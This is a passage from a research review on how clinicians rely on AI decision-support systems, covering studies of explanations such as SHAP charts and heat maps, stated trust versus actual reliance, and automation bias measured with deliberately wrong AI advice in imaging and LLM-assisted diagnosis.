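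The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but got few useful answers, even with mock-ups. They then decided to show only the risk score and wait for questions. Infant 1 scored 1%, which matched the clinicians' own view, and they shrugged. Infant 2 also scored 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about this infant and had planned another examination in three months. Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

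The developers worked out how to respond by watching the clinicians disagree. One clinician thought a video showed signs of cerebral palsy, but her two colleagues did not. She replayed the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen and hardly speaking, and then they both agreed with her. The developers then built a graph showing a risk estimate for each five-second window of the video, so that clinicians could go straight to the moments with high estimates and judge for themselves.

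They first used the graph with infant 3. The overall risk was 8%, but the estimates rose in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little without other signs. Hanne was pleased that she could now compare what she saw with what the model detected.

The graph showed when the estimate rose but not why, and the clinicians themselves proposed the fist as the reason. In Rizzo and colleagues' terms, the five-second estimates are model evidence and the fist is an interpretation, which nobody tested. The model may have responded to the infant's legs instead. Sporsem and colleagues call this danger an illusion of understanding. Clinicians who believe that a system reasons as they do may give its output too much weight.

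Infant 8 was the only case of serious disagreement. The clinicians had judged the risk to be low, but the system estimated it at 76%, and most of the five-second estimates were above its 35% cut-off. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. Because the estimates were high across most of the video, she could not use the graph to find one short passage to check, as she had with infant 3, so she watched the recording again. She then did a structured assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

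The output led Hanne to question her own assessment, and she used further information about the patient to resolve her doubt. Nobody learned why the model had produced 76%, and unlike the physicians who question an LLM in recorded chats, she had no way to ask it. She may not have needed to know for this decision. Watching a video again takes little effort, and a poor result on the movement assessment is a reason for closer follow-up regardless of what the model had responded to. The missing explanation would have mattered much more if the clinicians had been considering an intensive treatment because of the score.

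Sporsem and colleagues do not report a later diagnosis, so it is unknown whether closer follow-up was the right decision. Hanne's reaction also illustrates a risk they describe, that a clinician who disagrees with the system may look for her own mistake and forget to look for the system's.

The other eight infants provide little evidence that the system can be trusted. About nine in ten children in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so software that rated every infant as low risk would also agree with experienced clinicians most of the time.

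The developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP or Grad-CAM and were surprised that the clinicians never asked how the model worked internally. The study did not compare the graph with those methods, so it does not show that the graph is better. Two of the paper's authors were also among the people studied, and one of them may profit if the system reaches the market. To limit bias, Sporsem and Finserås alone collected and analysed the data.

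Sporsem and colleagues connect the graph with "evaluative AI", an idea from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Miller argues that a system should present evidence for and against several possible answers, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. In his example, a program for skin cancer removes the unlikely diagnoses and shows what supports and contradicts each of the rest. The Norwegian system follows this idea only partly. It lets clinicians check its score the way they check a colleague's opinion, but it still gives one overall score and offers no competing diagnosis. Checking also takes time because staff replay videos, so a hospital that buys such a system to speed up its clinics may be disappointed.

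### Accepting part of a recommendation

The Norwegian study had only one sharp disagreement among nine infants, so it could not show how clinicians usually deal with advice they doubt. In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) chose cases to provoke such doubts. They asked 24 intensive care clinicians from a US academic hospital system to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients with sepsis, whose records they saw on a screen. Fifteen of the clinicians were attending physicians, the most senior doctors on the unit, and the rest were doctors in specialist training and advanced practice providers.

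This system recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for the next four hours, whereas sepsis alerts in routine use warn staff that a patient may have sepsis. The researchers had rebuilt a well-known model, the AI Clinician, using the records of 18,143 patients. The model places a patient in one of 750 groups according to vital signs and laboratory results, then estimates which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives that group the best chance of survival. Nobody had tested it in patient care, and the four cases had no agreed right answer.

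The patients appeared in random order, but the display changed in the same order for everyone:

1. The clinician saw the patient's record without AI advice.
2. A short text gave the recommended treatment.
3. A SHAP chart accompanied the text and showed the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's group.
4. A bar chart accompanied the text, ranked five possible treatments by the model's estimates, and showed how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

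The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than when it came as text alone, although some of that rise may reflect growing familiarity, since the displays were shown in a fixed order. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice. With only 24 decisions for each display, that difference could be chance.

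Sivaraman and colleagues also used the transcripts to sort the clinicians into four groups by how they behaved in the 72 decisions they made with AI advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice | Decisions unaffected by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted, changed or postponed parts of it | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely or not at all | 6 of 9 |
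| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of it every time | 0 of 6 |

Negotiation took several forms. One clinician did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another intended to start a vasopressor, saw from the bar chart that very few clinicians had done so for similar patients, and gave fluids instead. A third accepted the advice to start a vasopressor, then reread the record, noticed that the patient had received no fluids, and decided to add some. Seniority did not explain which group a clinician fell into, since both clinicians in the "trust" group and five of the seven in the "ignore" group were attending physicians.

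An adherence figure would have misrepresented these decisions. About 30 of the 72 matched the recommendation, but clinicians changed their plan completely to match it in only 12. In many of the other matches, the clinician would probably have chosen the same treatment anyway. A clinician who chose the recommended fluids but not the vasopressor would also have counted as disagreeing, even though the advice had influenced the treatment.

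Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians could use the advice and still correct it with what they knew about the patient. That seems right, but the model estimates the value of fluids and vasopressors in combination, so a clinician who accepts half of a recommendation is choosing a different combination with a different estimate, which the text display did not include. The bar chart was more useful here because it showed several combinations. It is unknown whether the negotiated treatments were better for patients than either the advice or the clinicians' original plans.

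The SHAP chart also led to a misunderstanding. One clinician went against the advice because the chart did not explain why a low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value related to kidney function, should favour fluids over vasopressors. This was a good question, but no version of the chart could have answered it, because the chart showed why the patient belonged to one of the 750 groups, and the treatment for that group was chosen in a separate step.

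Some objections were more about how clinicians work than about explanation. The model's dose levels came from the range of doses in past records, and a participant compared one of them, 75 ml of fluid over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they normally give fluid and check its effect within an hour or two. Eight expected the advice to follow sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors, and became sceptical when it did not. The model may have been right to depart from the guidelines in some cases, but the clinicians had no way to tell.

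Eleven participants said they would next collect more information at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. One described this as the way to settle a disagreement with the AI system over the amount of fluid. Hanne did much the same when she assessed infant 8's movements. Nobody in the sepsis study could do this because the patients existed only as records, so the study probably underestimates how often a disagreement would lead to new evidence.

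### Stated trust and actual reliance

Sivaraman and colleagues found that explanations improved clinicians' opinions but had little effect on their decisions. Many studies of trust collect only opinions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one of these used self-reports, such as survey questions about confidence or willingness to use a system. Only 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the output, and only 6 checked whether trust was appropriate to the system's performance. Some studies used more than one method.

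The most common finding, in 28 of the 57 studies, was an increase in stated trust or willingness to use the system. This does not show that clinicians use the system safely, because those who accept every output could give the same answers. The review concludes that existing studies cannot establish how much stated trust differs from actual reliance, or in which direction. In Küper and colleagues' dermatology experiment, trust poorly predicted how much people followed advice, which suggests that the gap can be large.

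Ten of the 57 studies described overreliance, automation bias or confirmation bias, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. The review does not count underreliance separately, but it cites two studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts, were reluctant to adopt a system, or examined its outputs with extra suspicion. It also cites two in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the system make errors, even though its overall performance stayed within the expected range.

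These are numbers of studies, not decisions, so they do not show that overreliance is more common than underreliance. A survey about trust would not detect either error. In the dermatology experiment, which counted both, underreliance was more common.

Early errors may also help explain why trust collapses. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a new user has a 65% chance of seeing at least one error in the first ten cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A clinician who knows the error rate beforehand can treat that error as expected, but one who assumed the system was reliable may abandon it and lose its help in the nine cases out of ten where it would have been right.

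Clinicians often propose judging a system by how well it agrees with them. One participant in the sepsis study suggested that a 95% match with their past decisions could be convincing, and most of the Australian participants trusted a system more when it fitted their own reasoning. A system that always agrees with a doctor can never correct her, although it is natural to look for agreement when no other evidence is available. Other participants in the sepsis study wanted a randomised trial, which would test whether patients did better when clinicians had the system's advice.

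The review's findings are mixed on whether explanations help clinicians judge cases where they disagree with the system. In 38 of the 53 studies it identified on explanations or displays of uncertainty, explanations such as heat maps, similar cases or confidence scores improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, the effect depended on the format, and some formats increased mental effort or encouraged overreliance. At least seven studies belong to both groups.

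## Experiments on explanations from prediction models

In experiments that tested explanations directly, adding a feature chart, a heat map or example images to a model's prediction has made little difference to clinicians' average accuracy. The explanations had clearer effects on clinicians' opinions and on how closely they followed the advice. To isolate the effects of an explanation, researchers have to compare a prediction alone with the same prediction plus an explanation. Many studies instead compare clinicians with and without an AI system, which mostly measures the value of the prediction.

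### What predictions contribute without explanations

*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a hospital physician's opinion article in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which AI assistance raised clinicians' performance by seven percentage points. Yet most of the human-AI teams did not outperform both the unaided clinician and the AI system alone, and some did worse.

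Research beyond medicine has found similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration across many fields, pooled 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts the effect at a particular hospital.

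A doctor working with an AI system can do better than she would alone but worse than the system would alone. Suppose the system answers 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a doctor who would get 75 right alone overrides it 20 times. If 8 of her overrides correct an error and 12 change a right answer to a wrong one, together they get 81 right. To do better than the system, she must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. A useful explanation would help her choose which answers to override.

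### Estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of predictions and explanations separately. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor in specialist training, used 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads to estimate how far pregnancies had advanced. They did this three times, at least a day apart. They worked first unaided, then with the model's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks, and then with an explanation as well.

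The model makes its estimate by comparing parts of a new image with parts of images from its training data. For each image, the explanation showed the most important comparisons and marked the matching regions, and participants learned to read it as "this looks like that". On average, four comparisons covered 80% of the model's reasoning. Because the model calculates its estimate from such comparisons, this explanation is closer to how the model works than a post-hoc heat map is, but it still doesn't show what two skulls have in common.

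| Measure | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

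Seeing the prediction reduced the average error by 7.8 days. Adding the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a modest harm. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

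Confidence rose slightly but significantly with the explanations, while trust and reliance did not change significantly. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10, which suggests that trust fell, but the change could be chance. The results do not support the sequence Nicolson and colleagues had expected, in which explanations increase trust, trust increases reliance, and reliance improves the estimates.

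The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the AI output:

**weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI estimate)**

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and she settles on 213, the weight she gave the model's advice is 13 ÷ 20, or 0.65. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The formula does not include the true gestational age, so it cannot show whether the change made her estimate more accurate.

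Nicolson and colleagues defined appropriate reliance as moving towards the model's estimate when it was better than the clinician's unaided one, and not doing so when it was worse. This avoids deciding how many days out an estimate must be to count as wrong. But the definition can count a good decision as overreliance. Suppose the true gestational age is 205 days, the sonographer first estimates 200 and the model estimates 215. If she changes her estimate to 205, she is exactly right, but her change is classed as overreliance because the model's estimate was worse than her first one.

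Underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance once the clinicians had the explanations. This was partly because the model was good, with an average error of 9.4 days. The clinicians therefore had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, and would have done better on average by copying the model. They normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, not by judging an image by eye, so they had less expertise to contribute than in their usual work.

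### An average of ten different responses

Six of the ten clinicians made smaller errors with the explanations and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Some of this spread is probably due to chance, since each clinician judged only 65 images, but a few clearly changed how they used the model.

One clinician's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of images with the prediction alone and 98% with the explanation. Seeing which area the model was using had increased this clinician's trust and understanding, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician lost interest in "what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its predictions. Two others agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the explanations had little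 room to affect them. One of these two wrote that proof of the model's accuracy was explanation enough.

Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, anything that persuaded them to follow it would have lowered their errors, and anything that discouraged them from following it would have raised their errors. If the model had been less accurate than the clinicians, these effects would have been reversed. The first clinician may have learned to recognise good estimates, or may just have become more willing to accept all of them.

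Nicolson and colleagues found that participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those who improved (the correlation between the rating and the change in error was −0.74). They suggest that people could tell whether the explanations were helping them. If this holds up, a hospital could let staff hide explanations they find unhelpful. However, they also cite an experiment on prescribing in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with its influence on their decisions. Their own study had ten participants, too few to settle the disagreement.

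Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, although a sample of ten would reveal only a very strong predictor. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped people who were not experts in reading X-rays but did not significantly help experts. This makes sense, since an expert may already have seen what the explanation points to.

Nicolson and colleagues would rather find explanations that most clinicians use in the same way than tailor them to each person. They suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines and training staff to read them. In the meantime, a hospital that checks only average performance could introduce an explanation without noticing that it makes some staff perform worse.

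### A SHAP chart with and without a clinical interpretation

The sonographers had to work out for themselves what a visual match meant. Another experiment in 2025 came closer to testing model evidence and interpretation separately. Doctors received the AI result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with the chart and a clinical interpretation. The table shows average scores by seniority. Residents are at an earlier stage of specialist training than fellows, and faculty are the most senior doctors.

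| Measure | Doctors | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| | Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| | Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | Faculty | 24.6 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| | Fellows | 27.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |
| | Residents | 25.7 | 28.8 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | Faculty | 15.9 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
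| | Fellows | 18.6 | 26.9 | 33.7 |
| | Residents | 19.4 | 26.6 | 31.6 |

Acceptance, trust and satisfaction all rose with each addition. Among residents, the interpretation increased the weight of advice by 0.14, compared with 0.08 from the chart. Residents may therefore have found someone else's interpretation of the chart more persuasive than the chart itself. Among faculty, the chart had the larger effect. The change among fellows, who initially followed the advice most closely, could be due to chance.

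The effect also differed by department. In emergency medicine, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83 across the three displays. Among surgeons it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance, yet their trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9, about as much as in the other large departments. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this difference between surgeons and emergency doctors.

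None of the three displays gave the interpretation without the chart, so they do not fully separate the effect of the evidence from that of the interpretation. A clear clinical comment might have persuaded doctors just as well by itself. Testing an interpretation that misdescribed the chart would also be useful. If doctors accepted it as readily as a sound one, the extra acceptance would be a response to fluent wording rather than to information about the model.

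An explanation that makes doctors follow all AI advice more closely helps with a good model and harms with a bad one, and it does not make doctors better at telling the two apart. Suppose the advice is 20 units too high and a doctor's first answer is exactly right. If she gives the advice a weight of 0.51, her final answer is about 10 units too high, and at 0.73 it is about 15. If instead the advice is right and her first answer is 20 units out, raising the weight from 0.51 to 0.73 cuts her final error from about 10 units to 5.

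Other experiments show how much this depends on which advice researchers present. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only on cases where the advice was correct. Anything that persuaded participants to follow the advice would therefore have improved their accuracy, so the improvement in the title is not evidence of better judgement.

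Orlowska's thesis reports the opposite situation. It studied explanations for a system that predicts whether COVID-19 patients should be admitted or sent home. Clinicians complied with 86% of the predictions, although only 50% were correct. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted wrong ones in at least 36% of cases. This shows that clinicians can accept a poor system's advice most of the time when they have an explanation, but not that explanations caused the overreliance, because Orlowska compared three kinds of explanation with each other.

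### Heat maps and a deliberately biased model

One of the main arguments for explanations is that they could help clinicians recognise a bad model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this idea. Clinicians saw predictions from both a standard model and one that was deliberately and systematically biased. The explanations were heat maps that should have revealed the bias.

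According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive AI predictions with explanations and 231 to receive them without. Participants included hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Six of the nine vignettes came with an AI prediction.

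Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they saw the biased model's predictions, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The 4.4-point gain is relative to having no AI at all, so it includes whatever the predictions contributed as well as any effect of the heat maps.

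A heat map can protect a patient from a biased model only if the clinician notices that the highlighted area is irrelevant to the diagnosis, concludes that the output is unreliable, and disregards it. She may fail at any step. Heat maps are coarse even when a model works well, so she could reasonably dismiss an odd one as imprecise. If the prediction also agrees with her suspicion, she has little reason to study the map.

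A smaller experiment from the same year used SHAP instead of heat maps and was also discouraging. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) studied a tool that advises whether to admit patients with cancer and COVID-19. Twenty-three health professionals judged five invented cases with the tool's score, then five others with the score, a SHAP chart and a plot showing the patient among earlier patients. Beforehand, 87% had said they were interested in which features contributed to a recommendation, but the explanations did not significantly change their satisfaction, trust or understanding of how the model worked.

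The tool assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it can recommend sending home a patient who needs treatment for a complication of chemotherapy. A SHAP chart cannot reveal that danger because it shows only the inputs the model uses. Wysocki and colleagues report some benefits, including less automation bias and help for less experienced staff, but also signs of greater overreliance in some participants. The evidence for less automation bias is weak because each half of the experiment had only one case with wrong advice, and the two cases involved different patients with different complications.

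Before the experiment, 96% of the participants wanted to know how uncertain the tool was, slightly more than asked about contributing features. The tool did not show its uncertainty. A warning that the model's training data included few similar patients might do more to prevent a mistake than a list of the factors behind its score.

### Heat maps compared with example images

Most later studies also find that explanations add little to accuracy, though it is still unclear whether some kinds work better than others. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging systems. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons were right in 82.5% of cases when working alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. As with the sonographers,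 nearly all of the gain came from the predictions. The heat maps had a small benefit on average but also did some harm, since 31% of the changes that explanations prompted were wrong.

Across 51 studies, Ud Din and colleagues found that heat maps and other feature attributions tended to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but the effects on their decisions were less clear. In several studies, both opinions and performance improved when clinicians saw example images or explanations based on clinical concepts, such as the border of a lesion. This is plausible because doctors already compare patients and use such concepts to describe lesions. But the studies differ in their tasks, models and participants, so comparing them cannot show that the kind of explanation caused the difference in results.

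A more direct comparison is less favourable to examples. DHInsights describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. They received an AI prediction alone, with text written by an LLM, or with images of similar conditions. The physicians did best with the prediction alone, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Example images did not help here, perhaps because similar-looking lesions can have different causes.

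Small studies sometimes report much larger benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heat maps. They always read each scan without the map first, so they had already seen the scan when the map appeared. A map that marks a tumour also shows that the model has found something, and the study does not separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

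### What vignettes leave out

In a vignette study, the researchers decide how often the AI output is wrong. The strep throat study included no wrong advice, while half of the predictions in Orlowska's study were wrong. An explanation that made clinicians more trusting would look helpful in the first study and harmful in the second, even if it affected clinicians the same way in both. The average accuracy measured in such a study therefore applies to a hospital only if the hospital's system is wrong about as often and on similar patients.

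Clinicians also have more time in an experiment than in practice. The sonographers took about 20 seconds per image with explanations and 17 without, a difference that could be due to chance, but nobody was waiting for them to finish. A clinician with a full waiting room might skip the explanation or accept it without checking. Vignettes also cannot show what happens to a patient after the decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that studies usually measure the short-term task performance of human-AI teams and seldom measure patient outcomes.

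Most importantly, a brief experiment gives clinicians little chance to learn when a system fails. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and argues that the meta-analysis reached a pessimistic conclusion about human-AI teams because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. The sonographers had never used heat maps, and the study recorded only their immediate reactions. A radiologist who compares heat maps with biopsy results for a year might learn which ones to distrust, or she might stop looking at them.

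## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

An accurate AI system makes too few mistakes for a short experiment to show how clinicians respond to them. Researchers measuring overreliance therefore plant wrong outputs among the right ones and record how often clinicians go along with the wrong ones. Clinicians at every level of experience have accepted wrong outputs, but estimates of how often vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

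### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious the image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, making them right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

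| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly in those cases. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high, an error that could send healthy women for further tests.

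The radiologists had some reason to trust the system, because it got the first ten mammograms right. A system that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was in the last 40 cases, has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.7¹⁰). It was therefore reasonable to conclude from the first ten that the system was much better than it was.

The gap between 79.7% and 19.8% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. In Küper and colleagues' dermatology experiment, the cases with wrong advice were harder than the rest, and the same may be true of the 12 mammograms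 with wrong suggestions.

Dratsch and colleagues' figures include every mammogram that a radiologist rated wrongly after a wrong suggestion, including those she would have rated wrongly anyway. Narrower counts give much lower figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, puts automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%. It found no increase under time pressure, but had too few cases to rule one out. Participants in a hurry did, however, move closer to the wrong outputs. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 14% of the cases where they could have done so.

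Clinicians may be no more susceptible to wrong advice from an AI than from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment that attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice impaired physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases.

### Cancers that the AI system missed

A system can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme as they interpreted mammograms with and without AI prompts. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the 60 mammograms included 14 on which the AI system missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm.

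AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found about 10 of these 14 cancers without AI and only 5 or 6 with it. Readers also looked at these images less often and for less time when they used the AI.

This fits an older explanation of overreliance. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. A reader who expects the system to mark cancers has less reason to search an unmarked image. Explaining each mark would not have helped, because the system had not marked these cancers.

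The comparison with unaided reading makes this stronger evidence of harm than the BI-RADS experiment, but the evidence comes from only ten readers and a test set in which nearly half of the AI outputs were wrong.

### The effect of experience

Other experiments also find that overreliance falls with experience. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on middle-ear infections. On its index of automation bias, a value above 1 means the supposed AI system drew participants towards wrong diagnoses. Students scored 1.4, doctors with up to five years' experience 1.2, those with six to ten years 1.1, and those with at least eleven 0.9.

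Experienced clinicians may resist good advice as well as bad. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used a real AI system that was usually right. When its diagnosis differed from a clinician's first diagnosis, professor-level ear specialists accepted its recommendation in 66% of cases and residents in 82%. In the 26 cases where professors rejected the advice, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11.

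Overreliance was a minor problem in that study. Across 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the AI output and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI output matched the correct diagnosis, so at most 13 of the new errors came from following the AI.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that scepticism similarly led to errors in diagnosing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the system supported it. In the ear infection study, however, the index of clinging to wrong answers also fell with experience. Overreliance therefore seems to decline with experience, but it is unclear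 whether underreliance increases.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appears to show the most extreme effect of experience, but its sample is very small. In the study, 21 clinicians and trainees each assessed four real cases, two of them with an AI system that underlined behaviours in the child's record matching the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. Participants made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong.

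| Participants | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 13 of 20 |
| Training complete | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 22 |
| All | 20 of 32 | 4 of 10 | 28 of 42 |

The drop to 40.0% is based on ten decisions and could be due to chance. The difference between trainees and trained clinicians was statistically significant, but the trainees' score of zero is based on four decisions. Participants were right 66.7% of the time without AI and did no better with correct suggestions.

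The cases and scoring also had problems. Six of the ten decisions with wrong advice concerned one child, whose record mistakenly retained a sentence saying that the child had autism. The system suggested that the child did not have autism, and four of the six participants agreed. This is not clear evidence of automation bias, because three of the six participants who read the same record without AI also got it wrong. Leroy and colleagues asked participants whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation but scored the answers against an expert's diagnosis. A cautious doctor might reasonably refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

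The underlined text was a form of explanation that let participants check the suggestion against the record line by line. It did not make them noticeably less confident when the system was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average confidence was 1.40 with wrong suggestions and 1.31 with correct ones.

### Errors in advice from a language model

Checking an LLM's diagnosis is harder than looking again at an area the system marked on an image, because it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether AI-trained physicians could detect errors in such advice. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and published it in NEJM AI in 2026.

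All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unmodified recommendations, which were free of errors, and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

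| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six vignettes. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, the reasoning score on those three was about 28 points lower. The effect of reading the bad advice was probably even larger, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

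The trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice, and it shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It does not show that the training was useless, since an untrained group might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than no recommendations, as the biased model did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial of an added safeguard.

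### Learning from patients' outcomes

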